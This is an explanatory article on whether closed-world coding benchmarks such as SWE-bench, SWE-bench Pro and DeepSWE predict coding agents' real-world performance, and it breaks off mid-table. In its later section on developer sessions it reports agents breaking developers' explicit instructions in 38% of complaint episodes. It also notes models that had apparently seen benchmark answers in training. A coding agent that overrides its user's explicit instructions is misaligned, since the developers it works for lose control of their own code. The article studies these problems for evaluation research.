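# Do closed-world coding benchmarks predict how AI agents perform in real software work?

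## What is a closed-world coding benchmark?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each system attempts every task, a program checks the results, and the system's score is the share of tasks it solved. AI companies publish these scores with nearly every new model, and readers often take a high score as a sign that the model can do a programmer's job.

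Most of these benchmarks are closed-world, meaning that the task description is complete, the system works without talking to anyone, and automated tests grade the result in a fixed environment. Real use is an open setting, where requests may be incomplete, requirements change, people answer and object, and others judge the result. How well a closed-world score predicts performance in an open setting depends first on what the benchmark's builders held fixed.

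### Agents, repositories and tests

Today these benchmarks test coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works on code in a loop, reading files, running commands, looking at the output and making edits until it stops. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from simpler uses of language models by their planning, memory and use of tools.

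The loop needs software, called a harness or, in many papers, a scaffold, to give the model instructions and tools, carry out its commands and enforce limits. One well-known harness, SWE-agent, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for obvious mistakes (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Every agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

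A repository holds a software project's files and the history of every change, so anyone can restore the project as it stood on a past date. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, users report bugs and request features by writing issues. Someone with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Good pull requests usually include unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code on a known input and check the result.

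### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this routine into a benchmark, and most later benchmarks borrow from its format. A small invented bug shows how the format works.

Suppose an open-source Python library has a function, `split_bill`, that divides a restaurant bill, given the total in cents and the number of people. A user opens an issue saying that `split_bill(1000, 3)` returns 333, 333 and 333, which loses a cent, and that the first person should pay any leftover cents. A maintainer writes a fix, adds tests for it and merges the pull request. Benchmark builders later find the pull request and restore the repository to its state just before the fix. They use the maintainer's code change as the reference patch and the tests as the answer key.

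The agent receives the text of the issue and the old repository. It sees neither the reference patch nor the tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. A competent agent would search for the function, run it to reproduce the missing cent, change the arithmetic, perhaps run whatever tests the project already had, and stop. An evaluation program then applies the agent's edits to the codebase and runs two groups of tests:

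- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place. Here, one such test checks that 1000 cents among three people gives 334, 333 and 333.
- Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the reference patch, and guard against new damage. One of them checks that 900 cents among three people gives 300 each.

Suppose the agent fixed the bug by always adding a cent to the first share. The 1000-cent test would pass, but the 900-cent test would fail because the code would return 301, 300 and 300. The task would then count as unresolved, with no partial credit. The resolution rate is the fraction of tasks on which the agent's change passes all the required tests.

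Real SWE-bench tasks are much bigger than this. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the reference patch changes about 33. To find these tasks, Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded every candidate without at least one fail-to-pass test. That left 2,294 tasks. Because SWE-bench includes only work that a machine could check, it isn't a random sample of what programmers do.

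### What makes the world closed

Five properties distinguish a task like this from the same job in an open setting. A benchmark builder can relax one and keep the rest, and benchmarks differ in how strictly they meet each one.

A task is completely specified if its text determines which result is right. Requests from colleagues often leave this open. If the user of `split_bill` had complained only about the missing cent, charging it to the last person would have been an equally sensible fix, but the hidden test would have rejected it. Benchmark builders need a single correct behaviour to grade by machine, and to be fair they have to tell the agent what it is. SWE-bench tasks did not always include this information. OpenAI describes one in which a user reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning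 with exact wording, which contributors had agreed on in a discussion that the agent never sees.

The agent also has no one to ask. In an open setting, it could ask the person who requested the change about the leftover cent, and that person might reconsider the request after seeing a first version. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-Bench Pro* that resolving an issue usually takes long exchanges among users, contributors and maintainers. For their benchmark, they collected what those exchanges had established and wrote it into the task in advance. Benchmarks leave out conversation mostly because of cost and fairness. A person would have to be available for thousands of runs and would be unlikely to give every model the same answers.

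A fixed environment usually means a container, a sealed package with the project, its dependencies and the right software versions, so that every run starts from the same state. Programmers at work share a codebase that colleagues are also changing, and they depend on outside services that break. Benchmark builders freeze all this to make results repeatable, since a test that fails because of the wrong Python version doesn't measure the agent's ability. Deng and colleagues had engineers build the containers by hand, then ran the tests several times against the reference patch and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. Isolation also protects the computer running the test from the code a model writes. Benchmarks differ most on internet access. Agents have none on DeepSWE, a benchmark from 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Terminal-Bench team gives agents open internet access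 but tells them not to look for solutions to the task.

"One attempt" means one submission. An agent may take hundreds of steps and run its own tests before it submits a patch, but no reviewer then returns the patch with comments, whereas maintainers routinely do this with pull requests. Allowing only one submission keeps costs down and treats all models alike, and feedback from the hidden tests would soon reveal the answers. Builders often repeat the whole benchmark to reduce the effect of chance, four times for DeepSWE, but the agent starts afresh each time and keeps nothing it learned from earlier runs.

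Finally, a closed-world benchmark uses automated tests to grade the code. Maintainers decide whether to merge a change by reading it, and they care whether it is clear, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether they want it at all. Tests check only behaviour, but they cost almost nothing to run and should give the same result every time, whoever wrote the code.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which also makes a coding agent, loosens two of the five. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro and that the agent is expected to infer what the maintainer wants. The benchmark grades each change with tests and a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written by the project's maintainers. A language model judges the criteria that tests cannot check, such as readability. A change that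 fails any criterion the maintainers consider essential scores zero. The agent still cannot ask questions and submits only once.

### From single functions to the suites of 2026

Modern closed-world coding benchmarks began with HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote 164 small problems by hand, each giving the name of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. The model wrote the body, and an average of 7.7 unit tests checked it. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared a model's text with a reference solution, which marked down correct programs that looked different. Running the code avoided this problem. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity.

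They also popularised a way of counting attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled solutions to a problem is correct. To estimate it, they drew *n* samples per problem, counted the *c* correct ones and averaged this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If two of five samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that someone already has the tests and can pick out a correct sample, so agent benchmarks usually report pass@1.

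SWE-bench moved the task from one function to a whole repository, and scores fell sharply. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It had to write each patch from files that a search program chose, so it was not working as an agent.

By August 2024 agents had reached 20% on SWE-bench, and OpenAI suspected that flawed tasks caused some of the remaining failures. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. The reviewers flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if even one reviewer raised a serious objection, a rule it admits was probably overzealous, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, in its best harness, resolved 33.2% of these, up from 16% on the original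 benchmark. An easier mix of tasks explains some of the increase, but the rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

OpenAI deliberately chose clear tasks for SWE-bench Verified because it wanted, reasonably, to know what a model can do when the task is feasible. That excluded many requests that a working programmer would have had to ask questions about. Brand and Denain, who think well of the benchmark overall, call what remains a somewhat biased subset of real coding.

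Deng and colleagues went further in the same direction with SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks are larger, with reference patches averaging 107 lines across four files, and some come from startups' private code, which is less likely to be in models' training data. People added a list of requirements to each description and, where the tests depend on them, the exact names of functions and classes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this setting measures models' ability to carry out a detailed request "rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity".

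Scores on both benchmarks climbed quickly. The best model in the Pro paper resolved 43.6% of the public tasks in September 2025. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% on Pro and 95.0% on Verified. OpenAI had already abandoned Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

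Benchmark builders have responded with harder suites. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine coding benchmarks across the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, three leading models of autumn 2026. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports. SWE-bench Pro appears in one, and SWE-bench Verified in none.

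| Benchmark | First release | Tasks | Origin of the tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | 164 | Hand-written single functions | Unit tests |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | Merged pull requests, 12 repositories | Project's own tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 500 | SWE-bench after human screening | Project's own tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | 1,865 | Past changes in 41 repositories, with rewritten descriptions | Human-reviewed tests |
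| Terminal-Bench | 2025 | 66 (version 4.0) | Community contributions | Task-specific checks |
| DeepSWE | 2026 | 113 | New tasks for 91 repositories | Hand-written behaviour tests |
| FrontierCode | 2026 | 150 | Maintainers of 36 repositories | Tests, rubric and language-model judge |

DeepSWE's builders wrote its tasks from scratch, so there was no public fix for a model to memorise. Terminal-Bench covers general command-line work, from data analysis to configuring networks, and its tasks keep changing. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates the first version, with 80 tasks, to May 2025. For version 4.0, in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team removed tasks that every leading model already solved, repaired 19 others and set a uniform eight-hour limit. Two Terminal-Bench scores can therefore come from different versions of the test. Models can still improve on the current versions of both benchmarks.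 InfoQ (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra as 74.1% on DeepSWE and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Who relies on the scores

Buyers see closed-world coding benchmark scores on product pages. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table showing the model at 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and its competitors lower. Some customers also run their own tests. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street refers to the firm's internal coding benchmarks. Berndt and colleagues point out that software engineering researchers use the public benchmarks to decide whether a new method for building agents beats an old one.

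Forecasters use successive benchmark scores to track how fast AI is improving, and AI laboratories do the same when they assess danger. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting its models' abilities as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks from those models. In 2024, the ability to complete software engineering tasks without human help was a key component of the framework's "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy. OpenAI therefore worried about a benchmark that made its models look weaker than they were. A score that is too low can badly mislead a safety team, although a company choosing a coding tool has more to fear from one that is too high.

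## What would it mean for a score to predict real performance?

A forecaster, a safety team and a company choosing a coding tool can draw different conclusions from the same benchmark score. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) borrow from psychological testing the idea that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws rather than to the test. A score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, so anyone who relies on the conclusion should state them and look for evidence against them.

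Even a modest conclusion from a benchmark score depends on assumptions. Suppose an agent resolves 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and a reader infers that it would resolve about 80% of new tasks of the same kind. The reader is assuming that the model did not see the benchmark's tasks in training, that those tasks are a fair sample of their kind, and that there are enough of them for a reliable estimate. Inferring how the agent will do at a particular company requires many more assumptions.

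### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at software development. A high SWE-bench Pro score indicates skill at software development only to the extent that passing hidden tests on past code changes reflects that skill.

Berndt and colleagues looked up what the builders of the nine benchmarks in their study intended to measure. They found an explicit statement for only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For six others, they inferred a label from the task descriptions, such as "software development capability" for SWE-bench Pro and "bug fixing capability" for SWE-bench Multimodal. They left out the ninth, FrontierSWE, because its launch post gave too little information.

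The metrics are narrower than the labels. Seven of the eight remaining benchmarks report a pass rate. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, uses a browser agent to try out each finished web application and reports the average share of workflows that succeed. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas add rubrics for qualities such as maintainability. Berndt and colleagues conclude that passing tests may be evidence that an agent can implement a change, but doesn't establish that it can understand requirements, design a system or review code. They also caution that a threat to validity does not prove that a benchmark is invalid, and they did not audit how the builders had validated their benchmarks. A narrow test can still track a broad ability if the skills involved are correlated.

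Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover the important parts of the ability being tested. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, checked this for CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, two benchmarks in which a model changes existing code according to a written instruction. They compared the benchmarks' 213 problems with records of real activity, including GitHub pull requests and use of Copilot Arena, a code-editor extension. More than 90% of the problems are in Python, which accounts for 20–30% of real AI-assisted coding. TypeScript, the most-used language on GitHub, does not appear. Front-end and back-end web development makes up 46% of real use, but none of CanItEdit and 24% of EDIT-Bench. Neither benchmark has problems on documentation, routine upkeep or build configuration, which together make up 31.4% of pull requests by humans.

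These comparisons are approximate because a language model sorted the problems into categories and Copilot Arena mostly records code completions rather than instructed edits. But gaps this large would remain even if a fair number of problems were misclassified. A team can make the same check for itself, and *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), which compares 2,487 tasks from five collections, recommends checking a benchmark's coverage against the changes the team has already completed.

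Convergent validity is the degree to which a score agrees with other measures of the same ability. Discriminant validity requires weaker agreement with measures of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both ideas to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Agreement is usually measured by a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.32 with SWE-bench over the 17 models that had scores on both. With so few models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. The weak correlation could also mean that editing code as instructed and fixing issues are partly different skills, or that one of the scores is noisy.

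Even if two benchmarks rank models similarly, they may not measure the same specific skill. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as strongly as two benchmarks for the same capability did. Their tests were all single questions with no agents involved, but the same could be true of coding benchmarks. If a new coding benchmark ranks models as SWE-bench does, both may be measuring general ability rather than programming skill.

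Ecological validity is how closely test conditions resemble the conditions where people apply the result. A benchmark that gives an agent a one-line request and a large company codebase has more ecological validity than HumanEval, where models write short functions from exact descriptions.

Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a later, separately measured outcome. To test it, researchers might record the scores of ten models, let developers work with each for some months, and then compare the scores with the share of each model's changes that the developers kept. This kind of evidence is scarce. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. In January 2025 the computer scientist Ehud Reiter wrote in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world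 utility?* that he knew of no data on whether a model that does well on SWE-bench also helps developers at work.

### Realism and prediction

Tests that look like real work probably often predict performance in it better than tests that don't. But a realistic test can still predict poorly, and a test can predict well without being realistic.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, wanted to know which base models would become good coding agents. Base models have not yet been trained to operate a harness, so they score close to zero on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers took successful runs by leading agents and found the first edit in each after which the tests passed. They turned each of these edits into a multiple-choice question, in which a model had to pick the successful edit from alternatives that fail the tests. Answering such questions is not a programmer's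 job, but across ten base models, accuracy on them had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the models' SWE-bench Verified scores after agent training. For HumanEval, which requires a model to write code, the rank correlation was −0.39.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got a similar result with about 100 questions from ordinary benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, planning and writing short programs. They chose questions that helped predict scores on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For a model left out of the fitting, the predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average, at under 1% of the cost of running the agent benchmarks. However, both studies predicted scores on other benchmarks. They show that a test can predict a result without resembling the task behind it, but not whether the same questions would predict performance in real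 software work. This method may also stop working once developers start training models on the questions.

A benchmark built from real code can still give unreliable measurements. SWE-Perf asks agents to speed up code in real repositories and uses real improvements as its reference patches. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran those patches on several machines. Only 11 of 140 met the benchmark's validity rules every time, largely because many patches barely changed the running time. A score that varies this much between machines can't predict much about how an agent will perform in real work.

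EDIT-Bench takes its instructions from the daily work of nearly 500 developers, but the typical problem has only four tests. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined the 15 problems that none of 40 models had solved and found that faults in the benchmark explained 11 of them. One test requires the squares of 1, 1, 1 and 2 to add up to 5, so it fails models that correctly compute 7. Other tests are too lenient. Among the test suites that ran little of the edited code, 59% would have missed unwanted changes elsewhere in the file.

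Some companies say their benchmarks are both realistic and predictive. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, builds an internal benchmark from its own engineers' sessions. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain says the benchmark's rankings match developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. This is the right kind of claim because it concerns an outcome outside the benchmark. But Cursor has a commercial interest in the answer, and Jain describes the outcome only in general terms, as a mix of signals from live use.

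### Four things a score might predict

"Predicts real performance" can mean at least four things:

- The level of success: an agent that scores 80% will complete about 80% of the tasks that a company's developers give it.
- The ranking of models: if model A scores higher than model B, A will also do better at the company.
- The rate of progress: a ten-point gain on the benchmark will bring a similar gain at work.
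- Whether a model passes a threshold: it is now good enough, for example, to work without a reviewer.

Evidence that a benchmark ranks models correctly doesn't establish that it predicts their level of performance, the size of the differences between them, or whether they meet a required threshold. For example, three models might score 60%, 70% and 80% on a benchmark but complete 30%, 31% and 32% of tasks at work. The benchmark ranks them perfectly, but it overstates their completion rates by a factor of two or more and the gaps between them by a factor of ten. If a company needs a model that completes 50% of tasks, all three would qualify based on their benchmark scores, though none completes that many at work.

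ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was long the main test of image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed almost the same. When later work let experts give a picture several correct labels, the gaps between models shrank, so even a stable ranking did not reliably show how fast the field was improving. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank much better than claims about their level of performance.

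We can't assume that coding benchmarks are as reliable. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur point to results from Copilot Arena, where developers' choices in their own editors ranked models differently from fixed benchmarks. For absolute success rates, Gorinova, Baker and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, cite acceptance rates of 35–64% for pull requests written by agents, against scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures come from different tasks, and maintainers reject good code for many reasons, so the gap doesn't measure the benchmark's error, but it does suggest that a benchmark score shouldn't be taken as an agent's success rate at work.

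Good evidence about rankings exists outside coding. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests models' forecasts of what happens when a company changes something. It set its criteria in advance and compared its ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92 that reflects uncertainty about the real changes. One model fell from second place to fifth because the models in the middle had nearly equal scores on the real changes.

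A reliable ranking can still leave it unclear which models meet a threshold. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, three language models judged 1,602 runs and ranked them in nearly the same order. Two of nine models averaged at least 8 on the grading scale under two of the judges' scores, but none did under the third's. A safety team that has tied precautions to a threshold would need evidence about where to set it, which agreement on the ranking cannot provide.

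At least one study has directly tested whether progress on a coding benchmark predicts progress in real work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found no significant rise in the share of pull requests merged after upgrades to models that scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. However, developers were already merging about 95% of pull requests, so the share had little room to rise.

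### Correcting for a different mix of tasks

If a benchmark contains the wrong mix of tasks, one can try to correct the score. The method is to split the tasks into types, measure the agent's success rate on each, and average the rates using the shares found in the field:

field success = Σ (field share of type *t* × success rate on type *t*)

The sum covers all types of task. For example, a hypothetical agent might solve 52% of tasks with detailed requests and 44% of tasks with sparse ones. On a benchmark where 93% of requests are detailed and the rest are sparse, it would score 0.93 × 52 + 0.07 × 44, or 51.4%. At a company where only 12% of requests are detailed and the rest are sparse, its forecast success rate would be 0.12 × 52 + 0.88 × 44, or 45.0%.

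The mix has changed almost completely, but the forecast has dropped by just over six points. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates that go into it, here 44% and 52%. If this agent succeeded on only 20% of the company's tasks, the proportion of sparse requests could not fully explain that result.

Changing the mix can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival agent solves 60% of the detailed requests and 35% of the sparse ones. It scores higher on the benchmark (58.3% against 51.4%) but lower at the company (38.0% against 45.0%). A reversal like this requires each agent to be better at one type of request. How often it happens with real models depends on how strongly their performance on different types of task is correlated. *DevBench* (2026) reports rank correlations between types of coding task that range from 0.16 to 0.74, so reversals are possible. *Benchmark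 Transparency* (2024), an older study of language tasks, found that the mix of data affected rankings less than it affected scores.

The formula is plain arithmetic, but it works as a forecast only if someone knows the field shares and those shares stay the same. The shares could change if developers who get a better agent start giving it harder or vaguer work.

The task types also have to cover all the work the score is meant to predict, because no weighting can supply a success rate for work that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 31.4% of a company's tasks are of kinds missing from a benchmark, as upkeep and documentation are from the two editing benchmarks. If an agent succeeds on half of the rest, its overall success rate could be anything from 34% to 66%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises choosing tasks to match the claim from the start, so a team that wants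 to know how well an agent handles migrations between systems should test it on migrations.

A benchmark must also have enough tasks of each type. With 25 sparse requests, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, more than twice the eight-point difference in the example. CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench each have only two problems on writing tests. The benchmark must also record each task's type. Berndt and colleagues examined the task data of seven benchmarks and found that six name the repository, four give the programming language for each task and only two report difficulty. Most have task categories, but these differ between benchmarks.

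The assumption most likely to fail is that an agent's success rate on a given type of task is the same in the benchmark and at work. A sparse request at work may come with a larger codebase than one in a benchmark, or with a colleague who can answer questions. Success may also mean passing tests in the benchmark but satisfying a reviewer at work. Reweighting removes only the error caused by a different mix of tasks. Finer categories can help a little with the rest, but each contains fewer tasks.

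### Noisy and bunched scores

A weak correlation between benchmark scores and results at work may mean that the benchmark is a poor predictor, or that the measurements are too noisy to reveal a strong relationship.

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from lasting differences between the models rather than from chance. It runs from 0 to 1. If the errors in the two measurements are random and unrelated, then:

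observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the field results)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.30, or about 0.44. Even a true correlation of 1 would give an observed correlation of only about 0.55.

Reliability depends on which models are being compared. If chance moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), reliability is 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92, among models whose true abilities vary by 10 points. Among leading models whose abilities vary by only 2 points, it falls to 0.31.

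*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) measures this bunching on SWE-bench, using the published per-task results of 254 leaderboard submissions from 2023 to 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two agents each resolve 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all resolve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only 164 tasks distinguish them. The leading agents also rarely have specialities. The stronger of two leaders typically solves 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solves, compared with the 77.4% expected by chance.

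Liu and colleagues compared agents ranked next to each other on the leaderboard using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. Neighbours in Verified's top thirty typically disagreed on about 61 tasks and finished one task apart, so the disagreements split almost evenly, as coin tosses would. The test could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and agents scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 pairs. SWE-bench can therefore distinguish agents that are further apart, but Verified's leaders are too close to rank individually with the number of tasks it has. Liu and colleagues suggest grouping the top thirty into two or three broad tiers instead. They add that failing to separate two agents does not prove them equal.

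There is no easy way to make the benchmark separate the leading submissions. Dropping the tasks that the top twenty either all solve or all fail widens the spread of scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but it separates no more pairs, because those tasks never affected the comparison. Separating a typical pair of leaders would take roughly 26,000 tasks like the present ones. The analysis probably understates the difficulty, because it has only one run per submission and so leaves out the chance variation between runs. Newer models have even less room to improve, with Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% leaving 25 tasks unsolved.

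Liu and colleagues also estimated reliability from how consistently the tasks sort the agents. Reliability was 0.994 across all 134 submissions to Verified and 0.475 within the top ten. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the field results have a reliability of 0.6, the formula gives an observed correlation of 0.62 for all submissions and 0.43 for the top ten. A study of the ten best agents could therefore make a good benchmark look mediocre. The observed correlation could be even lower, because the true correlation also tends to fall when the models are similar.

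Field results also bunch together. If developers merge 95% of pull requests whichever model they use, a better model can raise the merge rate only a little, and the formula cannot correct for that ceiling. Noise could make a strong correlation look weak, but a useless benchmark would also produce a weak correlation. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need repeated measurements of both benchmark scores and field results, and enough models that differ in ability.

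## How do real requests differ from benchmark tasks?

To correct a benchmark score for a different mix of requests, researchers need a record of what developers ask agents to do. Companies that sell coding agents have such records but mostly keep them private. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) published the first large dataset that contains both developers' conversations with coding agents and the code the developers committed afterwards. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) used an early release of that dataset to rewrite benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, and measured how far agents' scores fell.

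### How SWE-chat records a session

Entire is an open-source tool that developers install next to a coding agent. It saves each prompt, reply and tool call, such as reading a file or running a command, on a separate branch of the project's repository. It also links the session to a commit, a set of changes the developer adds to the project's history. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with these logs, keep the ones whose licences allow redistribution, and remove names, email addresses and passwords. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls.

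Entire determines whether the developer or the agent wrote each line when the code is committed. To measure how much of the agent's code survives, Baumann and colleagues replay its edits in order, tag every line it adds, and compare the result with the commit. They use language models to label the data for questions of meaning, such as what a prompt was for or whether a session went well.

### What developers ask for

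The most common specific purpose of a prompt is to understand existing code, at 18.2%. Git operations such as committing and merging account for 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging for 12.1% each. Another 31.5% fell into a catch-all category, partly because the labelling model saw each prompt without the surrounding conversation, which is needed to tell the purpose of a reply such as "yes, go on".

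New code and debugging, which are most of what SWE-bench tests, make up about a quarter of prompts. Their share of the agent's working time is probably larger, because prompts about writing code took agents 6.3 minutes on average, compared with 3.5 minutes for prompts about understanding or testing code.

Agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average, but few sessions were close to that average. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and in 25.0% it wrote none and only explained, debugged or ran Git commands. People and agents shared the writing in the remaining 33.9%. Sessions in which the agent wrote practically everything rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

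After about 46% of prompts in Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. Including interruptions, the figure is 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. The most common type of user, which Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details of how the agent carries it out.

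Even so, most sessions seem to end well. A language model rated each one from 0 to 100 for success, and 87.5% scored at least 50, with an average of 73.2. Sessions with frequent pushback can still score well because the rating covers the whole session, including repairs the agent made after complaints. A benchmark that accepts one submission would have graded the agent before those repairs. The ratings leave out sessions that users abandoned without committing anything. If those made up 20% of all sessions and each scored 0, the average would drop to 58.6.

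Baumann and colleagues could match agents' lines to a commit without ambiguity in 47.7% of sessions. In those sessions, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit. Users deleted or left out about 30%, and the agent later rewrote most of the other lines that didn't survive. A deleted line isn't always a mistake, since a developer may ask for a quick experiment and then throw it away. The researchers also checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had returned in another form, and 92 had left no trace in the commit.

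That survival rate rose from 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, to 59.4%. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the dataset also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The survival rate can't show whether a benchmark score of, say, 80% is too high, because it is a percentage of lines of code and the benchmark score is a percentage of tasks.

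### How far SWE-chat can be trusted

Everyone in SWE-chat chose to install a new logging tool and publish the results, so the dataset covers early adopters working on public code. About 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository. Company codebases are missing, and agents could do worse there on old, undocumented code or better on tidy internal libraries.

The model's labels are less reliable than the counts of lines, tool calls and interruptions, which come directly from the logs. Baumann and colleagues checked the labels against the judgement of two people on 100 examples per task. The model was right about a prompt's purpose 76% of the time and about whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time, so the true pushback rate could differ noticeably from 46%. Success is even harder to rate, since the two people themselves agreed only moderately. Baumann and colleagues advise against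 taking any of these labels at face value.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that developers rarely described a complete task at the start. They gave a partial instruction, looked at the result and refined it over the following messages. The study covered 11,579 sessions from 899 developers who used Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside a code editor and saved their chats with a separate tool, SpecStory. Two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, so many of these developers had no colleagues who would need a request written out in full.

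Incomplete requests explain only some of developers' complaints about coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined SpecStory logs with part of SWE-chat, 20,574 sessions in all, and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of these episodes, and 44% of those misreadings were traced to gaps in the request, so misreadings of incomplete requests made up about 12% of all episodes. In one, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever. The most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. These shares are approximate because the model's labels for causes matched those of human experts 72% of the time.

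The mix of problems also varies with the setting. Command-line agents, which do more on their own, broke instructions in 49% of episodes, compared with 32% for agents inside an editor. Agents in the editor misread intent slightly more often. SWE-chat contains only command-line tools, so its mix of problems may not apply to people who use an agent in an editor.

### Sorting the information in a request

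Kim and colleagues studied how incomplete requests affect a benchmark score. They began with a taxonomy based on GitHub's forms for writing issues. In it, a bug report can contain five types of information. The table illustrates them with an invented report about a library for booking appointments. The last two columns give the share of real bug-fix requests and of benchmark bug reports that contain each type.

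| Information | Invented example | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | `next_slot` crashes with an IndexError when every slot that day is taken. | 99.8% | 100% |
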